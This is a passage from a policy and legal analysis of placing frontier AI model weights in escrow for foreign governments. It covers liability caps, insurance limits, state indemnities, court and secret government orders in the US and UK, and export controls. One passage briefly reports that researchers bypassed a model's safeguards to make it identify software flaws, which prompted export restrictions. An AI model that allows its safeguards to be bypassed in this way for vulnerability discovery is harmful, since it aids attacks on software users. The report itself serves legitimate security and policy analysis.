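NCC Group raised its liability cap to £2.5 million in its 2018 terms, which it filed for British government buyers in 2022. These terms cover the ordering of escrow services and the testing of deposits, while a separate escrow agreement governs custody. They exclude liability for lost profit, revenue and opportunity, whether direct or indirect, and for anything the other parties owe to outsiders. If people harmed by a stolen model sued the developer, the developer could not recover what it owed them from NCC Group under these terms.

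English courts can strike down an unreasonable cap on liability for negligence. If the cap is a sum of money, they consider what the firm could afford and whether it could have bought insurance, and both points would help an escrow agent here. The courts may also lack this power if English law applies only because the parties chose it, as might happen with a foreign firm, a foreign government and an American developer.

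### What the weights are worth

Weights have no market price because developers almost never sell them. The usual substitute is the cost of training, and estimates of it differ widely. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a training programme for a 2026 frontier-class model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, rising to between $1 billion and $3 billion per model in late 2027. Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, uses data from the research organisation Epoch AI to July 2026 and also puts the most expensive training run in the hundreds of millions, about ten times the cost of GPT-4. Matsuoka (2026), in *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030*, estimates roughly $1.5 billion for a 2026 run and between $18 billion and $38 billion by 2030. His figures come from a scenario model, not from any developer's accounts.

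| Terms | Cap | Share of a $1.5 billion training cost |
|---|---|---|
| Iron Mountain form, 2016 | About $2,000, or $4,575 in the first year | Up to 0.0003% |
| NCC, older escrow contracts | £500,000 | 0.04% |
| NCC Group, 2018 ordering and testing terms | £2.5 million | 0.2% |

Even at the lower estimates, the caps cover almost nothing. A $2,000 cap would cover one dollar of every $150,000 spent to train a $300 million model.

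A developer would argue that even $1.5 billion is too low, because the final training run follows a long series of experiments, many of which fail. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found that final runs took 9.6 per cent of such spending at OpenAI, 12.3 per cent at Z.ai and 22.6 per cent at MiniMax. If those ratios held for a $1.5 billion run, the research computing behind it would have cost between $6.6 billion and $15.6 billion. Some of that research also goes into later models, though, so a thief who took one set of weights would not have taken all of the research's value.

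The escrow agent's lawyers would point out that weights lose value quickly. Matsuoka estimates that a company can reach the previous frontier's level by further training an open-weight model, partly on a stronger model's answers, for about a fortieth of the cost of a new frontier run. That would be under $40 million today, and he expects it to fall towards $5 million by 2030. Neither side could cite a sale of similar weights, so the contract should state a value in advance and reduce it as newer models appear.

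### What the firm could pay without a cap

Even if the developer persuaded Escode to accept unlimited liability, Escode might be unable to pay a large claim. A $1.5 billion claim would be about four times the $370 million that TDR Capital's funds paid for the business, and 36 times its yearly earnings (EBITDA). Even a $300 million claim would equal most of the purchase price. That price also overstates what a claimant could collect, because it reflects what Escode might earn in future from its customers, many of whom would leave after a theft on that scale.

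The claimant could not normally recover the rest from the owners. Shareholders in a limited company risk losing their investment but don't owe the company's debts. A separate subsidiary that held only the weights would make it easier to control a change of owner, but it would make this problem worse because it might own little more than a vault. The government and the developer would need a guarantee from the parent company. If they wanted more than Escode is worth, they would need one from TDR's funds, which have no obvious reason to give it.

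The developer may be hundreds of times richer than the firm it is suing, and a developer that rich would care far more about keeping the weights secret than about collecting damages. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's filing for a stock market listing, that Anthropic has $131 billion on hand. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, it spends the equivalent of Escode's sale price in about three and a half days.

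Unlimited liability would also raise the fee. If the chance of theft were 1 per cent a year (an invented figure), the expected loss on a $1.5 billion model would be $15 million a year. A firm that carried the full risk would have to charge that much plus the cost of the vault and a profit. Agents can charge $2,000 because they cap their liability at one year's fees.

### The insurance behind the promise

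Under its form contract, Iron Mountain must keep professional liability insurance of $1 million per claim, crime insurance of $2 million, and general liability insurance of $1 million per event and $2 million in total. It must also keep $5 million of umbrella insurance, which pays out once a claim exhausts another policy. The required policies do not include cyber insurance.

General liability policies mostly cover injuries and physical damage, so they would be of little use after a data theft. Even if the other three policies paid in full, which is unlikely, they would provide $8 million, about 0.5 per cent of $1.5 billion. Crime policies commonly cover stolen money and goods but not stolen information, and professional liability policies usually exclude deliberate wrongdoing. If an employee sold the weights, the claimant might escape the cap by proving wilful misconduct, but the insurer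 might then refuse to pay.

Liability insurance also does not increase what the firm owes. If a contract limits a claim to $2,000, the insurer pays at most $2,000, whatever the size of the policy. The customer's own rights under the policy can be limited in the same way. A recent certificate for Iron Mountain's records business, attached to Cook County's *Amendment No. 2 (Version 2)*, adds the Illinois county to the general liability policy only to the extent of the liabilities Iron Mountain accepted in the contract. So a larger policy without a higher cap mainly protects the escrow agent, not the government that negotiated it.

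The notice provisions are also poor. If an insurer cancels one of these policies, it notifies the developer's contact, so the beneficiary might not learn that the cover has lapsed until after a theft.

### How much cover anyone could buy

A company that wants a large cyber policy buys it in layers from many insurers. Nobody publishes a list of the largest policies, but the known figures are in the hundreds of millions. The American bank Capital One told investors in 2019 that its cyber cover was limited to $400 million. Marks & Spencer, a British retailer, expected a 2025 cyberattack to cost it about £300 million and received £100 million from its insurers. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for AI risks, although one of the newspaper's sources put the amount much lower.

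The insurer Munich Re estimated global cyber insurance premiums at about $16 billion for 2025. A single payment of $1.5 billion would use up nearly a tenth of that. Insurers pay claims of this size in other markets, such as property, where they have decades of records for estimating the risk, but they have no record of thefts from escrow vaults that hold frontier weights.

Even a very large cyber policy might not cover the main loss, which is the lost value of the weights. These policies typically pay for investigating an attack, restoring systems, lost business and claims by people whose data leaked. They commonly exclude the lost value of the policyholder's trade secrets, because it is hard to agree on that value or tell how far a secret has spread. Covering this loss would require a special policy with an agreed value, and the insurer would probably want to inspect the vault before quoting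 a price.

Custodians of digital currency have bought insurance for something closer to weights. They protect information, the secret keys that let anyone who has them spend the coins. BitGo, an American custodian, has advertised $250 million of insurance, and its rival Gemini announced $200 million in 2020 for coins whose keys it keeps offline. Both sums are well below what a large custodian holds. In February 2025 hackers took about $1.5 billion in digital currency from the exchange Bybit, a theft that the FBI attributed to North Korea. Bybit borrowed enough to replace the coins within days, since one coin is as good as another, but no purchase could make a stolen model secret again.

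Gold is easier still to insure, because it has a daily price and a thief can't copy it, but investors in gold often go without full insurance. The SPDR Gold Trust, an investment fund with more than $100 billion of bullion, does not insure its gold. Its custodians have their own policies, but the fund cannot claim on them. If the custodians are negligent, they are liable up to the gold's market value. A bank that stores gold can take on that liability because its own assets are very large, but an escrow firm as small as Escode could not.

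### War and state-backed attacks

Insurers have long excluded war from their policies because it could bankrupt them by causing losses to many customers at once, but older exclusions were poorly suited to cyber attacks. In 2017, malware called NotPetya, which the United States and Britain attributed to the Russian military, spread from Ukraine to companies around the world. The drug maker Merck claimed about $1.4 billion under its property policies, but its insurers refused to pay because they considered the attack an act of war. A New Jersey appeals court ruled for Merck in 2023, reasoning that the exclusion required military action, and the remaining insurers settled in early 2024.

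Since the end of March 2023, Lloyd's of London, the largest specialist insurance market, has required its members' stand-alone cyber policies to exclude certain state-backed attacks. The exclusion must apply at least to attacks that seriously damage a state's ability to function or its security capabilities. A quiet theft of weights would not normally stop a state from functioning, but an insurer could argue that it damaged the security capabilities of a government that kept the weights in reserve for its cyber defence. Some policies go further and exclude any loss from a state's cyber operation, however limited its effects.

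An exclusion applies only if the insurer can show who was behind the attack, which may take months or prove impossible. If the beneficiary's own intelligence service publicly blamed a foreign state for the theft, it would help the insurer refuse the claim, but keeping quiet would give up a chance to deter the next theft.

Under Iron Mountain's form escrow contract, no party is liable for a failure caused by war, terrorism or other events outside its reasonable control. If a top intelligence agency stole the weights, Iron Mountain could argue that no firm in its position could have stopped the theft, and the views of some of RAND's experts would support that argument. The parties should agree that an attack excuses the agent only if it had every promised security measure in place at the time. Escrow London accepts no liability at all for internet intrusions into its electronic upload service,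 so a developer that used the service would bear that risk.

### What money can replace

Money is a better remedy for the developer than for anyone else harmed by a theft. The theft reduces the developer's sales or lets a rival catch up, and a large enough payment could in principle make up for that. Payment would not restore the developer's lead or its reputation with its home state, but courts regularly compensate companies for losses like these.

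If a fire or a careless employee destroys the deposit, the government's loss depends on when it happens. In normal times the developer can send another copy, so the damage is small. During a cut-off, sending one may be illegal, which would leave the government with nothing to run. Compensation could pay for computing power or for people to adapt an open-weight model, but not for a frontier model if every company that makes one was under the same order. The government would also struggle to prove the amount of its loss, since governments don't earn profits from defending their networks.

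The contract could remove the need for that proof by setting agreed damages, a sum fixed in advance for each day the agent fails to deliver after a valid release. English courts generally enforce such a clause if the sum is not out of all proportion to the interest it protects. At £100,000 a day, a refusal would cost Escode a year's earnings in about ten months. This would give the firm a reason to keep good backups and prepare for a release, and that preparation matters more to a government than the payment. If the law forbade the release, a court would be unlikely to make the firm pay for obeying the law.

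The people most exposed to a theft have no contract with anyone involved in the escrow. A criminal group with an unrestricted frontier model might attack hospitals or banks in countries with no connection to it. The Iron Mountain form gives outsiders no rights, so victims would have to sue for negligence. They would need to show that the attackers used the stolen model and that the agent owed a duty to strangers for a crime someone else committed, and few could show either. Those who succeeded would share the remaining assets of an agent that was probably already bankrupt.

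### A state indemnity

Governments have sometimes covered risks that they wanted someone to take but that private insurers could not cover. American companies would not build nuclear power stations without protection against ruinous claims, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. Operators of large reactors now buy $500 million of private insurance each. If an accident costs more, all the operators contribute to a second layer of coverage, which brings the total to about $16 billion. Congress decides what to do about anything beyond that.

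Liability for rocket launches works similarly. An American launch company insures itself against claims by outsiders up to an amount set by the regulator, at most $500 million. If Congress approves the money, the government may pay claims above that amount, up to a further limit that now exceeds $3 billion, though it has never had to.

Both schemes leave the first layer of losses to private parties, so that careless operators still lose money. An escrow agent could likewise bear the first £10 million of any loss, about a third of Escode's yearly earnings, and a state could bear the rest up to the agreed value of the weights. The comparison is weaker for the second layer, which reactor operators share among dozens of plants. There would be only a few frontier deposits, and an attack that worked on one might work on all of them.

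The beneficiary state is the natural one to give the indemnity, since it asked for the extra copy. At the hypothetical 1 per cent risk, most rich countries could afford the average cost of $15 million a year, and a group of allied governments could share it. The developer would want the beneficiary to waive its immunity from lawsuits and accept arbitration in a neutral place, because a foreign state's promise is hard to enforce otherwise. It might also ask for part of the money in advance, to be held in escrow by a bank.

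An indemnity might still fail to persuade a developer with $131 billion. It would be more useful to a smaller developer and to the escrow agent, which could then accept the work without risking its whole business. The agent's home state could give the indemnity instead, and would be better able to prevent a theft. But the state would then have a financial interest in a deposit that it might one day want to freeze.

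Any state that accepted the risk would want control in return. Britain's indemnity scheme for works of art lent to museums requires the museums to meet security standards. The US Department of Energy indemnifies the private contractors that run its nuclear laboratories against liability for nuclear accidents, even those caused by gross negligence, but it also inspects the contractors and can fine them for breaking safety rules. A state that covered the weights would want to approve the vault, vet the staff and decide whether to settle a claim.

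The escrow agent would still collect its fee, bear the first layer of risk and formally handle any release. The state would bear most of the financial risk and make many of the security decisions. If that state were also the beneficiary, the developer would have reason to doubt that the agent could refuse it a premature release.

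## Court orders, secret orders and seizure in the home state

Courts in an escrow agent's home state can order the agent to hand over the weights, even if the state does not insure the deposit, and officials there can sometimes obtain the weights in secret. Standard escrow contracts are written on the assumption that the agent will obey.

### The subpoena clause

A subpoena is an order to give evidence or hand over documents. The form contract published by the Joint Legislative Committee on the Budget would require Iron Mountain to notify the developer and the beneficiary immediately if it received a subpoena for a deposit, unless the law forbade that. The form sets no waiting period, so Iron Mountain could hand over the weights the same day. The developer or the beneficiary would have to bring any challenge, which Iron Mountain agrees to support only at their expense. The developer and the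 beneficiary also normally split Iron Mountain's own costs of complying, so a government beneficiary could pay half of them.

This duty to notify covers only orders from "a court or other judicial tribunal". Ministers and government agencies can also issue binding orders, and the form doesn't require Iron Mountain to tell anyone about those. Iron Mountain has used broader terms for hosted data, which are quoted in Law Insider's *Common use of Governmental Orders Clause in Contracts*. Those terms cover any legal demand from a government, and in them Iron Mountain warns that it "cannot prevent access by governmental entities". The firm may comply unless the customer persuades a court to cancel or limit the order.

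A foreign government can't object to an order it never hears about. Only the escrow agent could object, and it has not promised to. The deposit would look the same after the order was carried out, so the foreign government would keep paying its annual fee.

A better-drafted contract would help a little. It could cover orders from ministers, and require the agent to challenge both the order and any ban on telling its customers about it. It could also require the agent to wait for a ruling before complying, if the law allows that. But no contract can entitle the agent to break a lawful gag order.

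### American subpoenas and search warrants

In an American lawsuit, a lawyer for either side can subpoena documents from a company outside the dispute, including an escrow agent, without asking a judge first. Authors who are suing a developer over its training data might want to examine the weights, though they would normally ask the developer for them. The agent or the developer can object, and a judge may cancel a subpoena for trade secrets or let only named experts see them. This kind of subpoena is the American power least dangerous to a foreign government, because the agent can normally tell its customers about it.

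Prosecutors can issue similar subpoenas in the name of a grand jury, a group of citizens who decide whether to charge someone with a serious crime. They might do so if they suspected that someone had stolen the weights or exported them unlawfully. The jurors and prosecutors must keep the investigation secret, but a company that receives a subpoena usually does not have to, unless a court orders it to. The company can ask a judge to cancel the subpoena, but it is unlikely to succeed. In *United States v. R. Enterprises* (1991), the Supreme Court said that an objection to relevance fails if there is any reasonable possibility that the material will help the investigation.

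Federal agents with a search warrant can arrive at the vault unannounced and take the disk. A judge must first find probable cause that the disk holds evidence of a crime, but the escrow agent need not be a suspect. In *Zurcher v. Stanford Daily* (1978), the Supreme Court upheld a police search of a student newspaper for photographs of other people's offences. The escrow agent's staff would normally know about a search and could tell the customers, although a judge can sometimes delay notice. Anyone with a claim to the disk would have to ask for it back afterwards.

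### The CLOUD Act

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 sets separate rules for companies that store or process other people's data over a network. Congress amended it with the CLOUD Act in 2018, after Microsoft resisted a warrant for emails stored in Ireland. A company covered by the Act must now disclose data in its "possession, custody, or control" wherever it keeps that data.

Whether the Act covers an escrow agent depends partly on how the agent received the weights. For storage companies, the Act covers material that a customer sent electronically and that the company holds solely to store or process. Weights uploaded to an electronic vault might qualify, though the agent could argue that it also holds them to test them and release them to someone else. A disk delivered by courier would probably fall outside the Act, which gives an offline vault a small legal advantage. Prosecutors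 could still use an ordinary subpoena or search warrant.

If the Act applies, a judge can forbid the escrow agent to tell its customer about the order, though the agent can challenge the ban. The agent can also use a special procedure to object that the order conflicts with foreign law, but only if the customer is not American and the foreign country has a data-sharing agreement with the United States, as Britain and Australia do. If the court regarded an American developer as the customer, the agent could not use this procedure, even if the foreign beneficiary objected.

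### Section 702

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets American intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad and compel companies to help. A special court approves the programme each year, but not individual targets. In 2024, after an unnamed company persuaded the surveillance courts that the old definition didn't cover it, Congress extended the duty to help to almost any service provider with access to equipment that carries or stores communications. The new definition exempts hotels, homes and restaurants, among others, but not escrow firms. Escode's online vault could fall under it, while a firm that kept only offline disks could argue that it stored no communications.

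Even so, the agencies would struggle to use section 702 to take weights. They may target only foreigners outside the United States, and an American developer's deposit is not a foreigner's communication. The beneficiary government, however, is an obvious target. The agencies could read its messages to the escrow agent and learn that it was about to claim the weights, which would give the US government time to stop the release. The agent could contest the order before the special court, but the order would be secret, so the beneficiary would not know about it.

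Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act expired in June 2026, but existing court orders let collection continue until 17 March 2027, according to *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026). Companies must still hand over material until then. Some lawmakers feared that companies would go to court to avoid this, but *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026) reported that advocates on all sides expected such challenges to fail. Congress was still debating renewal in November. The debate is mostly about Americans, so a foreign government is unlikely to gain much from it. For example, *Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, Explained* (Goitein, 2026) criticises the law for letting the government spy on Americans.

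### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Under Title I, he can require companies to accept federal contracts and give them priority, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). In February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, threatened to use the Act against Anthropic, which did not want the military to use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. The administration apparently dropped the threat within days, as Lawfare reported, so no court ruled on the limits of the Act.

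Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, separates the government's well-established power to have its orders for an existing product filled first from two broader powers, to compel new contracts and to allocate goods and services. The government could try to compel an American escrow agent to supply the weights, but by default a company may refuse an order for something it doesn't supply, and an escrow agent doesn't sell weights. Ordering the weights from the developer would be simpler.

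The allocation power is more dangerous for a beneficiary, because the president might use it to reserve the deposit for American defence. Presidents have barely used this power since the Korean War, so nobody knows whether a court would accept such a use. The Act also protects companies from claims for damages when they obey an order, so a beneficiary that lost its deposit this way could not make the escrow agent pay.

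The Act doesn't impose general secrecy, though a particular contract might be classified. Refusing an order can be a crime. Rozenshtein therefore expects a company to comply under protest and immediately ask a court to suspend the order, which can take only days. Before a beneficiary could ask for the same relief, it would have to show that an order addressed to someone else affected its own legal rights.

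The president could once requisition property under the Defense Production Act, but Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. A year earlier, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without Congress's authority. A president who wanted to confiscate a deposit would therefore need another law. Most of the Act's remaining powers were due to expire on 30 September 2026, and a bill before Congress would have extended them by five years, the Congressional Research Service reported in August. President Trump was still using the Act in October, to increase oil production (Jeyaretnam, 2026, *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production*).

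### British production orders and secret notices

In England and Wales, police can ask a judge for a production order over material that a business holds in confidence, a description that closely fits an escrow deposit. The judge must have reasonable grounds to believe that someone has committed a serious offence and that the material would be valuable evidence. The escrow agent normally gets notice of the hearing and can oppose the order, but once notified it may not destroy the material. The police don't have to tell the developer or the beneficiary. The agent usually can, but warning them could be a crime in certain investigations, including some into terrorism or money laundering.

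The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 allows much more secrecy. With a senior judge's approval, a minister can give a telecommunications operator a technical capability notice, which requires it to remain able to provide data when the authorities lawfully ask. The operator may not reveal the notice without permission. The definition of an operator also covers services that store communications online, so an escrow firm with an upload service might qualify. A firm that received only disks by hand would have a good argument that it was not an operator.

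Apple's dispute with the British government shows how such secrecy works. In early 2025 newspapers reported that the Home Office had ordered Apple to keep access to data its users had encrypted. Apple withdrew its strongest encryption for iCloud in Britain and went to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance. According to the tribunal's judges, Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), the Home Office wanted even the existence of the claim kept secret. The tribunal refused, and later dismissed the claim because circumstances had changed. Apple brought a second claim in July 2026.

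On 19 November 2026 the tribunal confirmed that Apple had received a notice, ending almost two years of official silence (Martin, 2026, *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*). It has not decided whether the notice was lawful, and the full hearing is due in the first half of 2027.

An escrow agent would probably not do as well as Apple. The tribunal relied partly on how much the press and American politicians had already revealed, and a vault with one or two government customers would attract far less attention than iCloud. Apple still had to leave the room for part of the latest hearing, while a lawyer appointed to assist the tribunal argued points in Apple's favour.

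The notice also limited what a friendly government could learn. According to a letter from two members of the US Congress, quoted by Carmichael and colleagues, Britain let Apple brief the American vice president and attorney general but not discuss the matter in further detail with Congress. A beneficiary would likewise need Britain's permission to hear about a notice concerning its own deposit. It also cannot count on diplomacy to end such a demand. In August 2025 the US director of national intelligence announced that Britain had dropped its demand, but by October the Financial Times had reported a new order.

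Britain's intelligence agencies can also obtain weights without asking the escrow agent. A warrant under the 2016 Act can let them take data secretly from a computer. Under the Intelligence Services Act 1994, a minister can authorise MI5, the domestic security service, to enter a building. Neither power depends on the target being a telecommunications operator, so an offline vault would not protect the weights. The agent or the beneficiary could complain to the tribunal, but only if something made them suspicious.

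### Emergency and wartime powers

The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 gives British ministers a requisition power that the American president has lacked under the Defense Production Act since 1953. In an emergency that threatens serious damage, ministers can make regulations to requisition, confiscate or destroy property, including an escrow agent's disks, with or without compensation. They must lay the regulations before Parliament, which has seven days to approve them, and the regulations lapse after 30 days unless renewed. The escrow agent or a beneficiary with a sufficient interest could challenge them in court. No government has yet used this power. A major cyber attack might meet the test for using it, but a dispute with an ally over an AI model probably would not.

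In wartime the Crown has still older powers that do not come from statute. In 1942 British forces destroyed oil installations in Burma to keep them from the advancing Japanese army. In 1964 the House of Lords ruled in *Burmah Oil v Lord Advocate* that the owner was entitled to compensation, but Parliament removed that right by statute the next year, including for past losses.

### Disclosing, withholding and destroying

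An order to disclose the weights is often the least harmful kind for a foreign government, because the escrow agent still has its copy and the beneficiary can still claim it. If the agent and the developer share a home state, that state can go to the developer anyway. The danger is greater when their home states differ. An American developer, for example, might refuse to deposit its weights in London if it thought British intelligence could copy them.

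An order to withhold the weights defeats the purpose of the escrow. It is also easier to carry out, because the agent only has to do nothing. If the agent could not reveal the order, it could blame the delay on an ordinary dispute. Destroying the weights would be worse, because a new government or a court can lift an order to withhold them but can't restore them.

| Power | Gives the state a copy | Stops a release | Destroys the deposit |
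|---|---|---|---|
| American subpoena | Yes | No | No |
| American search warrant | Yes | If agents take every copy | No |
| Stored Communications Act order | If the Act covers the escrow agent | No | No |
| Section 702 | Doubtful | No | No |
| Defense Production Act | Arguable | Arguable | No |
| British production order | Yes | Only if police take every copy | No |
| British intelligence warrant | Yes | Not its usual purpose | Not its usual purpose |
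| British emergency regulations | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Most of these powers exist to collect evidence or intelligence, so few would stop a release. A state that wanted to block one would more probably use export controls or sanctions. The Iron Mountain form suits a temporary freeze reasonably well, because the firm's duties resume once the law permits them, but this would not help a beneficiary if the state had already destroyed the deposit.

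### Storing the deposit abroad

For $750 a year, Iron Mountain would keep a deposit at a remote location of the client's choice. The home state's police can't normally search a vault abroad, but its courts can still order the firm to hand over the deposit. In the 1980s an American grand jury demanded records from the Cayman Islands branch of the Bank of Nova Scotia, a Canadian bank with an office in Florida. The bank objected that Cayman secrecy law barred disclosure. The court fined it $25,000 a day until it complied, a total of more than $1.8 million.

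A subsidiary under foreign law offers more protection, provided it is really independent. American courts ask whether the company before them has the legal right, or in some courts the practical ability, to obtain the material, so a parent that can log in to its subsidiary's vault would not be protected. Britain's Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that the Serious Fraud Office could not use its powers to demand documents held abroad by KBR, an American company with no business of its own in Britain. The court accepted that a British company would have to produce documents it held overseas.

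Escode's structure makes this defence hard to use. Because its British and American branches have the same owner, an American court could put pressure on the whole group even if a British company held the disk. For the defence to work, the British subsidiary would need its own directors, engineers and computer systems, and a constitution that stopped the parent from demanding the weights.

The subsidiary's own state could also make it a crime to comply with foreign orders. France has such a law, but in *Aérospatiale* (1987) the US Supreme Court held that American courts could still demand evidence from French companies. The escrow agent would then have to choose which country's law to break. Moving the deposit also puts it under the host state's power, so a government should choose a host it trusts at least as much as the agent's home state.

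### Holding only encrypted weights

An escrow agent that never had the key could obey an order to disclose the deposit without revealing anything useful. Apple, for example, did not have the keys to files protected by its strongest encryption, so it could not read them even when the law required it to. The Iron Mountain form rules out this defence because the firm receives the keys along with the deposit.

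The British government required Apple to stay able to provide the data, and Apple stopped offering the encryption in Britain. A government could similarly try to order an escrow agent to accept only deposits that the agent can open. The agent would be in a stronger position if the developer had encrypted the weights before delivery, because the power to demand the removal of encryption covers only protection applied by the operator or on its behalf.

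The state could instead act against whoever has the key. British law lets the authorities demand a key from anyone who has it and forbid that person to mention the demand. Refusal can bring up to five years in prison in national security cases. If the developer keeps the only key, its home state can forbid it to hand the key over, leaving the beneficiary with a disk it can't read. Splitting the key between several countries would make this harder. Encryption can't prevent a state from confiscating or destroying the disk.

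### Whether the deposit is a foreign state's property

Courts generally may not seize another state's property to satisfy a judgment, unless the state uses it for commercial purposes. A government beneficiary might try to use this rule, known as state immunity, to protect the deposited weights. Defending a country's networks is not a commercial purpose, so the commercial exception might not apply. But the government may own nothing in the vault before release. The developer keeps its rights in the model, the escrow agent may own the disk, and the government has only a contractual right to receive the weights if certain events occur.

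In the English case *AIG Capital Partners v Kazakhstan* (2005), creditors tried to seize money and securities that custodians in London were holding for Kazakhstan's central bank. The judge ruled that the assets were immune, and read "property" broadly enough to include contractual rights in assets held by someone else. A government could rely on this ruling to argue that its rights under an escrow agreement also count as property. But the custodians were holding assets for the central bank's benefit from the start, whereas an escrow beneficiary may never become entitled to the weights.

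The parties could strengthen the claim by making the government the owner of the disk from the start and encrypting the weights so that it could not use them before release. The developer might accept this if the contract gave the government no rights in the model until then. Immunity would still be poorly suited to the problem, because it mainly stops courts from enforcing judgments against a state. An order that forbids a private firm to release a disk is not a judgment against the disk's owner, and Britain's State Immunity Act does not apply to criminal proceedings.

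The closest precedent is a dispute between Timor-Leste and Australia. In December 2013, Australian intelligence officers raided the Canberra office of a lawyer for Timor-Leste and took documents that Timor-Leste claimed as its own. Timor-Leste sued at the International Court of Justice, which in March 2014 ordered Australia to keep the material sealed while the case continued. Australia returned the material in 2015, and Timor-Leste dropped the case before a final ruling. A government may therefore get some protection for its property held by a private firm, but Timor-Leste had a much stronger claim to its lawyer's files than a beneficiary has to unreleased weights.

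### What an international organisation has that a firm lacks

An international organisation would not have to prove that it owned the deposit. Under a 1946 convention, documents that the United Nations owns or holds are inviolable wherever they are, so states may not search or interfere with them. The convention also protects the organisation's property from requisition and confiscation, including by executive order. Weights on a disk might not count as documents, but an agreement with the host state could define them as such.

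Even this protection can be lost. In 1987 the House of Lords held that papers the International Tin Council, an organisation based in London, had authorised its staff to give to outsiders were no longer part of its protected archives. An organisation that hired a commercial escrow agent to store weights might weaken its protection in the same way, unless its agreement with the host state covered the agent's vault.

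A private firm has no such status and can't acquire it by contract, because the escrow agreement binds the developer, the beneficiary and the agent but not the state whose police might seize the weights. Only that state can give up its powers, by treaty or by passing a law.

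## Export controls and sanctions on the escrow agent

A state can block the release of escrowed weights without seizing them. Export controls make it an offence to give certain technology to foreigners without a licence, and sanctions forbid dealings with particular people or organisations. Where either applies, the escrow agent breaks the law if it gives the weights to the beneficiary, even if the contract requires it to.

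### The June 2026 directive

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations for defensive security work. On 12 June the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic an is-informed letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one company without a general rule. According to NewsTimes' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, Anthropic had to get an individual licence before exporting, re-exporting or transferring the models to any country or "foreign person". The letter threatened civil and criminal penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were needed.

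The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify software flaws. Anthropic tested several weaker models and found they could identify the same flaws.

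Commerce eased the controls on 26 June with a second letter, which exempted certain "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The approved partners were American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Anthropic was still negotiating access to Mythos 5 for its international partners when Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June.

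The US lifted the restrictions conditionally. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and that Lutnick said his department could reimpose the restrictions. A developer that has made such promises would probably have to discuss a foreign deposit with Washington before making it.

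### The dispute over the legal basis

The letter cited two legal authorities. A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation lets Commerce require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these authorities to restrict every foreign person in every country.

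The 2018 Act also calls for several departments to identify emerging technologies together, with a chance for the public to comment. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one (S&P Global, 2026). A challenger could argue that Commerce skipped a step the Act requires.

Most of the legal argument has been about whether using a model remotely counts as an export. The Commerce Department published three opinions between 2009 and 2014 saying that remote access to software generally does not. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it lacked that power. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user who sends a prompt never sees the model's weights or source code. Legion LegalTech, an American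 customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order cancelled. The government lifted the controls a week later, so a court may never decide the question.

A victory for Legion LegalTech would do little for escrow, because weights are the part of a model that export law covers most easily. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein 2026) calls them the "cleanest fit" for export-control powers because they are the technology itself. A Harvard Law Review piece similarly says that giving someone access to the weights is probably a "release" of technology. A court could rule that Commerce may not use export controls on chatbots and still leave intact its power over a disk of weights.

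A beneficiary could still argue that the regulation is aimed at hostile countries' military intelligence services, not an ally's cyber defence agency. It could also argue that American law defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, and that the letter, as Mayer Brown notes, did not name any such item. Both arguments are respectable, but the 2018 Act exempts export decisions from much of the usual court review, and an escrow agent that released the weights before a ruling would commit an offence if the arguments turned out to be wrong.

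### The withdrawn category for weights

For a while, American regulations explicitly covered AI weights. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which created a control category, 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. According to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025), sending such weights anywhere in the world required a licence, which Commerce would refuse by default. The rule also covered some weights trained abroad on chips made with American technology, so a government could not necessarily have avoided it by choosing a French developer.

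The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office, found a year later that the rule was still legally in effect, although many commentators had taken the announcement for a repeal. Commerce formally rescinded the rule only in November 2026, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

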